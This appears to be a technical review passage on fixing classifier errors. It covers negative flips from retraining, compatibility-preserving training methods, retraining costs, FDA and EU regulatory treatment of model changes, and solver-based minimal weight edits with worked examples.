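Even complete replay, which means retraining on all the old data along with the new, turns some correct predictions wrong. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, tested it on three text classification tasks with the smaller version of RoBERTa, repeating each experiment with ten seeds. They fine-tuned the pretrained model on part of the data, then added more examples of the same classes. When they continued training the first network on all the old and new data, 1.6 to 2.8% of the test answers went from right to wrong. When they started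 again from the pretrained model with the same data, 3.0 to 3.4% did.

### New examples and new classes

New data can also make correct predictions wrong by changing how common each class is. Suppose a network has learned accurate class probabilities for its training data. By Bayes' rule, the odds it gives to "squirrel" over "sea lion" are proportional to the ratio of squirrels to sea lions in that data. If the owner triples the number of squirrels and retrains the network, these odds triple on every input, and the squirrel logit rises by $\log 3$, or about 1.1, relative to the sea lion logit. If squirrel is the only alternative, any photograph that the network had classified as a sea lion with less than 75% probability is now classified as a squirrel.

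This calculation assumes that the new squirrels resemble the old ones, so that only the proportions change. Byrd and Lipton's results on importance weighting suggest that the shift will fade if a large network trains long enough to fit every example.

Adding entire classes does more damage. Each new class has its own logit, which can exceed the correct class's logit on an input from an original class. For *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on half of ImageNet's classes and then another on all 1,000. On test images from the original classes, the error rose from 25.55% to 28.40%. Of these images, 9.15% went from right to wrong and 6.30% from wrong to right.

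They also fine-tuned only the final layer of a pretrained vision transformer on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, again starting with half of the classes. Adding the other half changed 7.08% of the answers on the original classes from right to wrong and corrected only 0.92%. Similar classes interfere with each other most. In a small demonstration with ten classes, adding dogs disrupted what the network had learned about cats.

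Their remedy adds a constant to the logits of the new classes during training and removes it afterwards. Because the constant already raises the new classes' scores, the network learns to give them a smaller lead of their own and the old classes a larger one. On its own, this would make the network worse at recognising the new classes, so the method also trains it to imitate both the old network and a reference network trained on all the classes in the ordinary way. On ImageNet, one version lowered the negative flip rate from 9.15% to 6.09%, while the overall error stayed almost the same (32.76% instead of 32.88%). Corrections on the original classes rose from 6.30% to 6.96%. The method requires an additional training run for the reference network, and the constant has to be tuned for each dataset.

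### Why new errors hurt users

People who work with a classifier learn where it fails. For example, an assistant might be right in 80 of 100 cases, and its user might recognise the other 20 and decide those without it. An update then raises the number of correct cases to 85, but ten of the 15 remaining errors are in cases where the user had learned to trust the assistant. The user accepts all ten, so the user and assistant together make more errors than before, even though the assistant alone makes fewer.

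In an experiment reported in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), by Bansal and colleagues, participants made 150 decisions with advice from a classifier. An update at the 75th decision raised the classifier's accuracy from 80% to 85%. The human-AI teams improved when the update introduced no new kinds of error, but performed worse than before when it did, despite the better advice. The paper also reports simulated updates in three high-stakes domains, which showed that a classifier trained on more data could be more accurate yet surprisingly incompatible with its predecessor.

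As a remedy, Bansal and colleagues propose a loss that penalises a mistake more heavily if the old model did not make it. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) describes the resulting trade-off between compatibility and accuracy. Other software can also depend on the old answers, and Yan and colleagues give this as a reason companies seldom update their classifiers despite steady improvements in the research.

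### What the remedies cost in corrections

Several other techniques keep the new network close to the old one. Distillation adds a penalty for differences between their outputs on the training inputs. Prior weight decay moves every weight slightly towards its old value at each step, and Mixout resets a random selection of weights to their old values. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises movement according to each weight's importance, with a term of the form

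$$\lambda \sum_i F_i \left(w_i - w_i^{\text{old}}\right)^2,$$

where $F_i$ is the average squared gradient of the log-probability of the correct class with respect to weight $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength. The last technique applies after training. It averages the weights of the old and new networks:

$$w = \alpha\, w^{\text{old}} + (1-\alpha)\, w^{\text{new}}.$$

(Here $\alpha$ is the old network's share, between 0 and 1, and not a learning rate.)

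Schumann and colleagues compared all of these, using full replay with each. The table gives the percentage of test answers that each method broke and corrected when the researchers added data for existing classes. The corrected percentages are calculated from the reported accuracies and negative flip rates. MASSIVE contains commands to a virtual assistant, Banking77 contains bank customers' questions, and AG News contains news articles.

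| Method | MASSIVE: broken / corrected | Banking77: broken / corrected | AG News: broken / corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| New start from the pretrained model | 3.3 / 4.9 | 3.0 / 6.4 | 3.4 / 6.4 |
| Continued training of the old network | 2.8 / 4.2 | 1.6 / 5.1 | 2.4 / 5.7 |
| with distillation | 1.5 / 3.2 | 1.5 / 4.5 | 1.7 / 4.6 |
| with prior weight decay | 2.0 / 3.6 | 1.3 / 4.3 | 1.7 / 4.8 |
| with Mixout | 1.8 / 3.0 | 1.4 / 4.4 | 1.6 / 5.0 |
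| with EWC | 1.6 / 3.1 | 1.2 / 4.5 | 1.6 / 4.5 |
| with weight averaging | 1.4 / 3.0 | 0.8 / 3.5 | 1.5 / 4.5 |

On MASSIVE, weight averaging and a new start reach the same accuracy of 83.4%. Averaging turns 1.9 points fewer correct answers into wrong ones, but it also corrects 1.9 points fewer errors. At equal accuracy, a method that prevents one more negative flip must also make one fewer correction. Many of the lost corrections may be the chance swaps that any two runs produce, in which case losing them does no harm. But the experiment did not single out errors that the update had to fix, so an owner who retrains to fix 200 known errors has to check those 200 again after applying any of these remedies.

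Distillation can pass the old network's errors to the new one, because the old network's output on a misclassified input is itself wrong. Yan and colleagues' version, focal distillation, gives six times as much weight to examples that the old network classified correctly. Distilling only on those examples worked much less well. When they retrained ResNet-18 on the same data, focal distillation reduced the broken answers from 6.44% to 2.35% and the corrected ones from 6.39% to 2.12%. When they doubled the number of training images per class in another experiment, ordinary retraining broke 4.0% and corrected 8.9%, while focal distillation broke 2.9% and corrected 6.5%. Focal distillation therefore prevented about 1.1 points of new errors but lost 2.4 points of corrections.

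Cormier and colleagues' earlier method had a similar effect on the errors. It blended each training label with the old model's prediction if the prediction was right, and weakened the label if the prediction was wrong. In nine tests with models simpler than neural networks, it usually reduced churn by about 20%, and by 46% at most.

The methods also differ in how much computation they need. In Schumann and colleagues' tests, training took 1.1 times as long with prior weight decay, 1.6 times with Mixout and 1.9 times with EWC, which also needed roughly one more pass through the data to calculate the importances. Changing the strength of any of these methods requires another training run. Weight averaging adds no training time, and an engineer can try different values of $\alpha$ after training. Averaging 16 new networks before mixing in the old one cut the broken answers on MASSIVE to 0.7%,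 but it required 16 training runs and left only 2.4% corrected.

Averaging depends on the two networks having similar weights. Schumann and colleagues found that continuing to train the old network kept it in the same low-loss region. When they started again from the pretrained model, the new network ended up three times as far from the old one, with a region of high loss between them, so averages of the two performed badly. Harmon and colleagues had little success with averaging after much heavier training. For two of their three language models, mixing in even a small share of the original weights lowered performance, and they suspect that the weights had moved too far.

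An owner can also keep the old network in service and send it the inputs on which the new one seems likely to fail. Sheng and Lu tried this with 10% of the inputs in three cases. On one set of programming problems, this recovered 29.4% of the broken answers and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. The other two cases showed no net gain, because the old network also gave wrong answers to inputs that the new one had got right. Sheng and Lu chose the signals for predicting failure after seeing the results, so an owner who must choose them in advance should expect less.

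## What retraining costs and what it requires

Retraining takes computing time, training data and correct labels, and in a regulated product it may also need a new approval. Direct edits avoid only some of these requirements. In 2021, Sotoudeh and Thakur's first argument against retraining was the computing time, because training SqueezeNet took "days or weeks" on the best hardware. That argument is now much weaker for small image classifiers.

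### Computing time

The number of arithmetic operations in a training run for an image classifier is about

$$C \approx 3 \times F \times n \times E,$$

where $F$ is the number of operations needed to classify one picture, $n$ is the number of training pictures and $E$ is the number of passes through them. The factor of 3 arises because each training step first classifies the picture and then works backwards through the layers to find the gradient. The backward part takes about twice as many operations, since every layer has to compute the rates for its own weights and also the rates for its inputs, which the layer before it needs.

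Classifying a picture with ResNet-50 takes roughly 8 billion operations, and training on one takes about three times as many. A standard run passes through ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training pictures 90 times, which amounts to 115 million pictures and about $3 \times 10^{18}$ operations. Nvidia's H100, an accelerator chip from 2022, can perform at most about $10^{15}$ operations per second. Even at a tenth of that speed, the run takes about eight hours. SqueezeNet needs between a fifth and a twelfth as many operations per picture, depending on the version, so loading the pictures may take longer than the arithmetic. At 5,000 pictures a second, loading all 115 million takes 6.4 hours.

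These figures are for a single run with settings that the engineer already knows. Trying five learning rates with three random seeds each takes 15 runs, or nearly five days on one chip, but 15 chips could finish overnight. Fine-tuning takes far less computation. Training ResNet-50 on 200 photographs for 100 passes takes about $5 \times 10^{14}$ operations, or five seconds at the same speed. Some solver-based repairs take longer than that, so the owner of a small classifier has little reason to choose a direct edit to save computing time.

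Large language models are different. They process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. Tripling these two operations for training gives

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. (If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, $N$ counts only those.) A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, over two million times as many as the ImageNet run. If each chip sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, that is about 4.4 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, the final run alone costs almost $9 million, and 10,000 chips need 18 days for it.

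Nobody would repeat such a run to correct a few hundred answers. Fine-tuning the same model on 1,000 corrected answers of 500 tokens each, with three passes, takes a ten-millionth as much computation, the equivalent of 26 minutes on one chip. Memory is the bigger obstacle. A common training method stores about 16 bytes per parameter, or 1.1 terabytes for this model, so fine-tuning needs at least 14 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Methods that train only a small set of added weights need much less memory. For the largest models, then, the cost of full retraining is a real barrier, but it is a poor argument for direct edits because the owner could realistically fine-tune instead.

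### When the original data are missing

Retraining from scratch requires the original training data, and the person who discovers an error often doesn't have them. According to Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, this is commonly because the network came from a third party or the data are private. Even an openly published model may come without its data. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* reports that the EU exempts some open-source models from part of its rules if they are free of charge and their architecture, parameters and usage information are public, but the conditions it lists don't include publishing the training data.

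Sotoudeh and Thakur also list trade secrets, lost files and privacy rules that oblige companies to delete personal data regularly or on request as reasons the training data may be unavailable. Deletion also affects an owner who still has most of the data. Suppose a hospital trained a classifier on 100,000 scans and later had to delete 5,000 of them. If it now adds 200 misclassified scans and retrains, the new training set will have lost 25 scans for every one it gained, and the deletions may change more answers than the new examples do.

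The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lets providers of high-risk AI systems use sensitive personal data, such as health records, to detect and correct bias when other data, including synthetic data, aren't enough. The provider may not pass these data on, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first. So it can't train on them again in the next update, and that update may bring the bias back.

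An owner without the original data can still fine-tune, but has nothing to replay except similar examples collected elsewhere. Direct edits vary in what they require:

| Correction | What it needs besides the network |
|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | the original data and the new examples |
| Fine-tuning | the repair set, and preferably old or similar examples for replay |
| Sotoudeh and Thakur's repair of listed inputs | the repair set |
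| Sotoudeh and Thakur's repair of a whole region | a description of the region and of the outputs allowed there |
| Fu and Li's patch | the misclassified input and the outputs allowed around it |
| I-REPAIR | misclassified inputs, and others that the network classifies correctly |

A rule for a region of inputs can replace labelled examples. For example, an aircraft collision-avoidance network might be required never to advise turning towards another aircraft that is within a certain distance.

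All the direct edits in the table require access to the weights. A customer who uses a model only through its provider's online service cannot make these edits, but may be able to submit examples for fine-tuning if the provider offers that.

Methods that need only the repair set have no examples of the answers they should preserve. To compensate, Sotoudeh and Thakur use a solver to make the smallest possible change to one layer's weights. Fu and Li object that a small change in weights can still cause a large change in answers, even on inputs far from the error. The owner therefore needs other inputs to measure the damage, but these don't have to come from the original training set.

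### Labels

The repair set needs correct labels whichever method the owner uses. Labeling 200 everyday photographs takes only 3.3 hours of combined work if two annotators each spend 30 seconds on every picture. A label that requires a specialist or a laboratory test costs far more.

Checking the other answers usually takes more labels than the repair set does. But a negative flip can only occur where the predicted class has changed, so the owner can run the old and new networks on unlabelled inputs and label only those on which they disagree. Yan and colleagues' two ResNet-152 networks disagreed on 5,200 of 50,000 images. At 30 seconds each, one annotator would need 43 hours to label them. If a direct edit or fine-tuning changed only 1% of the answers, the labelling would take about four hours.

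Finding no negative flips in a random sample also limits how common they can be. If the true rate is $r$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ random inputs is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives $r \approx 3/n$, so if 300 inputs contain no flips, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. With 3,000 inputs, the limit falls to about 0.1%. This check needs no labels if the two networks agree on every input.

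The inputs for this check have to be separate from the repair set. Suppose a network classifies 1,800 of 2,000 test inputs correctly, and the owner uses the other 200 as the repair set. A table of exceptions for those 200 would raise the test score from 90% to 100% without correcting any new input. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical software, defines test data in its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) as data never shown to the algorithm during training. The agency recommends that test data generally come from several sites other than those that supplied the training data. It defines training data as data a manufacturer uses to build the model, including to define its weights. A repair set that a solver uses to choose new weights seems to fit that definition, even though no gradient training takes place.

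### Approval for medical devices in the United States

A manufacturer must generally make a new submission to the FDA before changing a device in a way that affects its intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. For devices that need full premarket approval, the strictest route, any change that affects safety or effectiveness requires a supplementary application unless an exception applies.

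Since December 2022, US law has allowed medical device manufacturers to get approval for changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan has three parts: a description of the intended changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol covers data management and retraining, and sets criteria that each change has to meet. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps this structure but is not binding.

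Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make any change the plan describes without a new submission, as long as it follows the protocol and documents the change. If it makes a planned change by another method, it will probably need a new submission. Releasing the change without one would generally make the device illegal to sell.

Authorising a retraining plan in advance can make retraining easier to approve than a direct edit. Healthcare Dive describes one of the FDA's examples, intensive-care software that raises an alarm when a patient is becoming unstable. The manufacturer might plan to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms. Once the FDA authorised that plan, the manufacturer could retrain without asking again. If it instead used a solver to change three weights, it would depart from the protocol and would probably need a new submission, even if the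 edit removed the same false alarms and changed fewer other answers.

A manufacturer that expects to use direct edits could describe them in its plan, because the guidance covers manual changes as well as automatic ones. But it has to specify the changes before it knows which errors will appear. It might specify a type of correction and set limits on the result, such as a maximum negative flip rate on a separate test set.

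### Substantial modification in the European Union

The EU's AI Act places its strictest requirements on high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants and AI in certain medical devices. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against those requirements. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains when a later change makes another assessment necessary. (CERRE is a think tank, and the series received support or input from Apple, Microsoft and Booking.com.) The law treats a system as new after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

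According to the European Commission's *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory text, automatic changes to systems that continue to learn in use do not count, as an exception, if the provider determined them in advance and the initial assessment covered them. A one-off direct edit is not automatic learning, so the provider would have to rely on the general definition and show either that the initial assessment provided for such an edit or that the edit does not affect compliance.

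The recital gives a change of software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance. This could matter for Fu and Li's method, which attaches a small network to the original, but regulators have not settled whether that counts as a change of architecture. An edit that only replaces existing weights does not change the architecture.

CERRE discusses two borderline cases that resemble retraining and direct editing, both involving software that screens job applications. In the first, the employer regularly retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications, which may change its accuracy differently for different demographic groups. In the second, the employer uses settings provided by the vendor to change the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. This may change the risks even though the code and training data stay the same. CERRE does not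 settle either case and asks for official guidance with examples.

An update can also cause problems outside the system it changes. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses software that scores the risk of an operation, and a second program uses that score to set how readily it raises an alarm after surgery. An update makes the first program more accurate for elderly patients, and a change plan covers it, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But the second program may perform worse, because it receives scores outside the range on which its maker tested it. A direct edit that changed the scores could cause the same problem, even if it changed no predicted class.

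Regulation 2026/1744 postponed the AI Act's high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, including recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The technical standards are also late. Only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated that month. Until the others are published, providers have little detailed guidance for judging whether a correction affects compliance.

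Systems already on the market before the cut-off don't have to meet the new requirements, including the conformity assessment, unless their design changes significantly after that date. The regulation's explanatory text doesn't define a significant change, so a provider of an older system might decide that leaving an error in place is safer than correcting it by any method.

### How much the size of an edit matters

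The FDA's test for a new submission and the EU's definition of a substantial modification both depend on a change's effect, not on the number of weights changed, and a very small edit can have a large effect. Many classifiers add a constant to each logit. Raising the squirrel constant by 4.7 changes a single parameter and corrects the squirrel that the network classified as a sea lion with 99% confidence. It also makes the network misclassify a real sea lion as a squirrel if the network had recognised it with 98% confidence and squirrel was the only alternative.

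A small edit can still reduce the work of getting approval. CERRE cites the EU's *Blue Guide* to product rules, which allows software repairs to count as maintenance if they don't affect compliance. Even after a substantial modification, the provider doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects the change doesn't affect. A provider who can prove that an edit changes nothing outside a small region of inputs can therefore argue for less testing, but retraining provides no such proof.

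For general-purpose models, such as large language models, the EU does consider the size of a change. CADE reports that a company that modifies someone else's model may take on a provider's legal duties, particularly if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For the 70-billion-parameter model above, a third is $2.1 \times 10^{24}$ operations. Fine-tuning on 1,000 corrected answers uses about 0.00003% of that, so this threshold gives a three-weight edit no advantage over ordinary fine-tuning.

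## Solving for the smallest weight change

One way to edit a network directly is to treat the weight changes as unknowns in a system of inequalities, with at least one inequality for each input that needs correcting. A solver then finds the smallest change that satisfies every inequality, or proves that no change can. This is simplest in the last layer, where each logit is a weighted sum of the hidden features.

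### Editing the last layer

Suppose a picture of a dog reaches the last layer as two features with the values (1, 2). The cat weights are (1, 0) and the dog weights are (0, 0.4), so the cat logit is 1 and the dog logit is 0.8, and the network answers "cat". Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be changes to the two dog weights, with the cat weights left alone. The dog logit becomes $0.8 + d_1 + 2d_2$. For it to beat the cat logit by a margin of 0.1, it has to reach 1.1, which requires

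$$d_1 + 2d_2 \ge 0.3.$$

Many pairs of changes satisfy this. The smallest total change is to raise the second weight by 0.15, because the second feature is twice as large as the first and so changing its weight has twice the effect. The dog weights become (0, 0.55), and the dog logit is higher, 1.1 to 1.0. To keep the largest single change as small as possible, the engineer would instead raise both weights by 0.1.

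Either edit also affects other pictures. For a picture with the features (1, 1.9), the original network gives a cat logit of 1 and a dog logit of 0.76. The 0.15 edit raises the dog logit to 1.045, which changes the answer from cat to dog. If the picture shows a cat, this is a negative flip. Inputs far from the corrected one can flip too. For example, the features (100, 190) now give a dog logit of 104.5 and a cat logit of 100.

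In general, for an image with features $v$ and correct class $y$, the new weights have to satisfy

$$(w_y - w_k) \cdot v \ge m$$

for every other class $k$, where $m$ is the margin. (A class's constant term counts as a weight on an extra feature that always equals 1.) All of these inequalities are linear in the weights. Minimising a linear cost under linear inequalities is a linear program, a standard problem that solvers can handle with millions of unknowns. The total size of the changes fits this form with one helper variable $t_j$ per weight. The solver minimises the sum of the $t_j$ while keeping each change between $-t_j$ and $t_j$. Using the same $t$ for all the weights minimises the largest change instead.

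The program grows quickly with the number of classes. A layer with $p$ features and $n$ classes has $np + n$ unknowns, and each image adds $n - 1$ inequalities. ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with 768 final features and the 1,000 ImageNet classes, has 769,000 unknowns. Nawas, Tao and Thakur, in *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers*, found that the solver ran out of memory on this network with more than 700 images. Their method, PRoViT, changes only the weights of classes that occur in the repair set. If the images belong to ten classes, that leaves 7,690 unknowns. To ensure that the correct class beats all the unchanged ones, PRoViT also requires its logit to exceed the highest logit that the original network gave the image. This is stricter than necessary, because the solver might have lowered that highest logit. The smaller program can therefore fail where the full one would succeed.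 PRoViT corrected 2,000 images in 24 minutes with a drawdown of 0.12%.

That success depends on the network. Nawas and colleagues report that last-layer repair doesn't work well on ResNet-152 and VGG19, two older image classifiers. *RepTran* describes a test of PRoViT's linear program on a different part of a vision transformer, the feed-forward layers of its final block. The program timed out on five of nine benchmarks built from Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs. On average, it also turned 22% more correct answers into wrong ones than RepTran's own search method did.

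With few classes, the last layer may have too few weights to satisfy every inequality. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, repaired language models that sort reviews into positive and negative. The last layer has 768 weights for each of the two classes, but only the difference between the two sets matters, which leaves 768 unknowns. One of their tasks had 108 sentences to correct and 800 whose answers had to stay the same. That gives 908 inequalities in 768 unknowns, which may have no solution, so they edited the second-to-last layer, which has 589,824 weights.

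### Why earlier layers are harder

A weight in an earlier layer has two effects. It changes how large a unit's output is, and it helps to determine whether the unit is on at all. Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate this with a network that has a single input number $x$ and three ReLU units. For positive $x$, only two of the units matter, and the output is

$$y = -\max(0, x) + \max(0, x - 1).$$

The unit in the last term switches on when $x$ passes 1. If $wx - 1$ replaces $x - 1$ in that unit, then at the input $x = 0.75$, raising $w$ from 1 has no effect until $w$ reaches about 1.33. The unit then switches on, and the output rises linearly with $w$. A linear program cannot describe a response with such a kink. A solver could treat "on" and "off" as separate cases, but 20 units already have about a million combinations of states for each input in the repair set.

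Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020), in *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*, used verification software built for problems of this kind. Such software normally searches for an input that makes a fixed network break some rule, but they fixed the input and searched for weights. If only one layer may change, the outputs of the layers before it stay constant for that input. The changes to the layer's weights can then be treated as the inputs to a new network, made up of the edited layer and everything after it. The software determines whether changes of at most $\delta$ can produce the required class, and repeating the search with different values of $\delta$ narrows down the smallest change.

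This method can take too long to be practical, because verification is NP-complete and the worst-case running time of known exact methods grows exponentially with the number of units. The new network also needs a separate copy for each input, so a repair set of 200 photographs would need 200 copies. In their experiments, Goldberger and colleagues edited only the output layer, which avoids much of this difficulty. Even so, they did not finish repairing a small aircraft collision-avoidance network. Their procedure corrected a known error, checked whether the network now obeyed the rule everywhere, and added any new violation to the list of errors to correct. They stopped it after several days, while it was still checking the third version.

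### Decoupled networks

Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid the exponential search by separating the two effects of a weight. Their decoupled network contains two copies of the original, an activation copy and a value copy, and processes an input as follows:

1. Both copies receive the input.
2. The activation copy runs as usual, which determines the units that are on.
3. Each unit in the value copy computes its own sum. If its counterpart in the activation copy is on, it passes the sum along unchanged, even if the sum is negative. If the counterpart is off, it outputs zero.
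4. The output of the value copy is the output of the whole network.

Before any edit the two copies have the same weights, so the decoupled network gives exactly the same outputs as the original. The repair then changes one layer of the value copy and leaves the activation copy alone, so no unit ever switches on or off because of the edit. For a network with three layers and a change $\Delta$ to the first, the output is

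$$N'(x) = W^{(3)} D^{(2)} W^{(2)} D^{(1)} \left(W^{(1)} + \Delta\right) x,$$

where $D^{(1)}$ and $D^{(2)}$ are tables of ones and zeros for the units that are on and off. Everything except $\Delta$ is fixed for a given input, so the output is linear in $\Delta$. If $W^{(2)}$ could change as well, the formula would multiply unknowns by each other, and the problem would no longer be a linear program. This is why each repair edits only one layer.

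The same equation has a shorter form for any layer:

$$N'(x) = N(x) + J_x \Delta.$$

Here $J_x$ lists the rate at which each output changes with each weight in the layer, and standard software computes it the same way it computes a gradient. The formula is exact for weight changes of any size in a decoupled network, whereas in an ordinary network it is only an approximation for small changes. The method also works with smooth activation functions such as tanh, where the value copy replaces the curve with its tangent line at the point set by the activation copy.

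The small network above can serve as a complete example. It outputs −0.5 at $x = 0.5$ and −1 at $x = 1.5$. Suppose the output at 0.5 has to lie between −1 and −0.8, and the output at 1.5 between −0.2 and 0. Let $a$ be the change to the weight on $x$ in the unit $\max(0, x)$. Let $b$ be the change to the weight on $x$ in the unit $\max(0, x-1)$, and $c$ the change to that unit's constant. The unit with the constant is off at 0.5, so the outputs are

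$$N'(0.5) = -0.5 - 0.5a,$$
$$N'(1.5) = -1 - 1.5a + 1.5b + c.$$

To meet the requirement at 0.5, $a$ must be at least 0.6. Setting $a$ to 0.6 lowers the output at 1.5 to −1.9, so $1.5b + c$ must be at least 1.7 to raise that output to −0.2. A unit of $b$ raises it 1.5 times as much as a unit of $c$, so the smallest total change is $a = 0.6$, $b = 1.7/1.5 \approx 1.13$ and $c = 0$. The repaired outputs are −0.8 and −0.2, each just inside its permitted range.

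The same weights would fail in an ordinary network, where the second unit would compute $\max(0, 2.13x - 1)$. This is already positive at $x = 0.5$ and adds 0.07 to the output, making it −0.73, which is outside the permitted range. An ordinary network can satisfy both requirements with $a = 0.6$, $b = 1.2$ and $c = -0.1$, but finding such a solution requires tracking when the units switch on or off.

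Fu and Li point out that decoupling doubles the number of parameters and makes the network's output discontinuous. In the example, the second unit still switches on at $x = 1$, but its value there is now 1.13 instead of 0, so the output jumps from −1.6 to −0.47 as $x$ passes 1. In an image classifier, such a jump could give two almost identical photographs different classes. Neither problem arises when the edit is confined to a linear last layer, because no later units depend on it and the new weights can go straight into the original network. Some later methods also keep a single network when they edit other layers.

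### What the guarantee covers

Sotoudeh and Thakur prove that if the solver finds a change to a given layer, the decoupled network gives a permitted output on every input in the repair set, and no smaller change to that layer would achieve this. They also prove that if the solver reports that there is no solution, no change to that layer of the value copy can satisfy all the requirements. The running time grows only polynomially with the size of the linear program.

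Even if one layer provably has no repair, changing another layer, or two layers at once, may still work. The same layer may also be repairable in an ordinary network, where an edit can change which units are on. Suppose the small network's output must stay at −0.25 for $x = 0.25$ but rise to at least −0.3 for $x = 0.75$. In the decoupled network, only the unit $\max(0, x)$ is on at these inputs, so the output is $-(1+a)x$. Keeping the output at −0.25 for $x = 0.25$ requires $a = 0$, which leaves it at −0.75 for $x = 0.75$, so no repair of the first layer exists. In an ordinary network, changing the second unit to $\max(0, 2x - 1)$ is enough, because the output is then −0.25 at both inputs.

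### The test on 752 photographs

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested the method on the nine-class SqueezeNet classifier and the 752 unusual photographs, 18.6% of which it had classified correctly. Each photograph adds eight inequalities, one for each wrong class, so the full repair set produces 6,016. They tried to repair each of ten layers separately and repeated the experiment with smaller sets of photographs. For comparison, they fine-tuned all the network's weights until it classified every photograph in the repair set correctly, once with batches of 2 and once with batches of 16.

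With up to 400 photographs, every layer could be repaired. With all 752, the solver succeeded on seven layers, proved that two had no solution, and timed out on one. Both fine-tuning runs also corrected every photograph. The methods differed in the accuracy they lost on about 500 ordinary photographs of the same classes:

| Photographs to correct | Drawdown of solver, best / worst layer | Drawdown of fine-tuning | Solver time, best layer / all layers in turn | Fine-tuning time |
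|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6% / 39.0% | 8.2–10.2% | 1.7 / 15 min | 5–9 min |
| 200 | 1.1% / 40.8% | 9.6% | 2.8 / 31 min | 12–27 min |
| 400 | 5.1% / 51.4% | 11.1–13.8% | 4.8 / 67 min | 34–69 min |
| 752 | 5.3% / 58.8% | 13.4–15.4% | 8.5 / 250 min | 82–153 min |

With the full set, the best solver-based repair reduced the net number of ordinary photographs classified correctly by about 26 out of 500, while fine-tuning reduced it by between 67 and 77. But that repair was to the layer that turned out to have the lowest drawdown. Repairing the worst layer left the network only about 35% accurate on ordinary photographs, even though that repair was also the smallest possible change to its layer. The network's owner needs labelled photographs to choose which layer to repair, and a separate set to measure the drawdown fairly afterward.

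The choice of layer also affects the speed comparison. Repairing the best layer took about 8 minutes, compared with 1.4 to 2.6 hours for fine-tuning. Trying all the layers took 4 hours and 10 minutes one after another, or 1 hour and 26 minutes in parallel. An owner might not have to try them all, since later layers consistently had lower drawdown in this network. All runs used CPUs, so the times are a poor guide to how the methods would compare on current accelerator chips.

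The experiment did not measure generalisation, but a second version of fine-tuning hints at it. This version changed one layer, penalised large changes, held back a quarter of the photographs, and stopped once accuracy on those began to fall. It caused no drawdown, but it never classified more than 28% of the repair set correctly, and with all 752 photographs it barely improved on the original 18.6%. Training the network on some of these photographs apparently did little to help it classify the others. A network that classifies all 752 correctly may therefore do no better on new unusual photographs.

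Neither method learned from ordinary photographs or had to preserve their classifications, which puts fine-tuning at a particular disadvantage. Fu and Li compared the same solver-based method with both fine-tuning and retraining on the original data. They used AlexNet, an older image classifier, reduced to ten classes, and misclassified photographs from the same collection. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs was 83.1% before correction. After correcting 50 photographs, it was 68.9% with a solver-based edit to the last layer and 66.9% with fine-tuning. Retraining kept accuracy at 82.1% but had corrected only 48 of the 50 photographs after 100 passes through the data.

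Retraining had no such shortfall on handwritten digits. Fu and Li corrected 100 misclassified digits from the test set of a network with 98.0% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 96.1% with a decoupled repair of the first hidden layer and to 81.9% with fine-tuning, while retraining raised it to 99.0%. The 100 corrected digits made up 1% of the test set, so they account for the entire rise. They also offset part of the loss from the decoupled repair, which is 2.9% of the test set when they are excluded. These results favour retraining for an owner who still has the original data, at least if a few remaining errors are acceptable.

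### Small changes with large effects

Fu and Li's objection that a small change in weights can cause a large change in answers applies even to the cat-and-dog example. Suppose the picture with features (1, 1.9) does show a cat, and the engineer requires its cat logit to stay at least 0.1 above its dog logit. The smallest edit to the dog weights now lowers the first weight by 2.9 and raises the second by 1.6, for a total change of 4.5, 30 times the original edit of 0.15.

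But the larger edit changes fewer classifications. Features from ReLU units are never negative, so the class depends only on the ratio of the second feature to the first. The original network classifies a picture as "dog" when this ratio is above 2.5. The smaller edit lowers the threshold to 1.82, and the larger edit lowers it to 1.95. The smaller edit therefore reclassifies every picture that the larger edit does, as well as those with ratios between 1.82 and 1.95.

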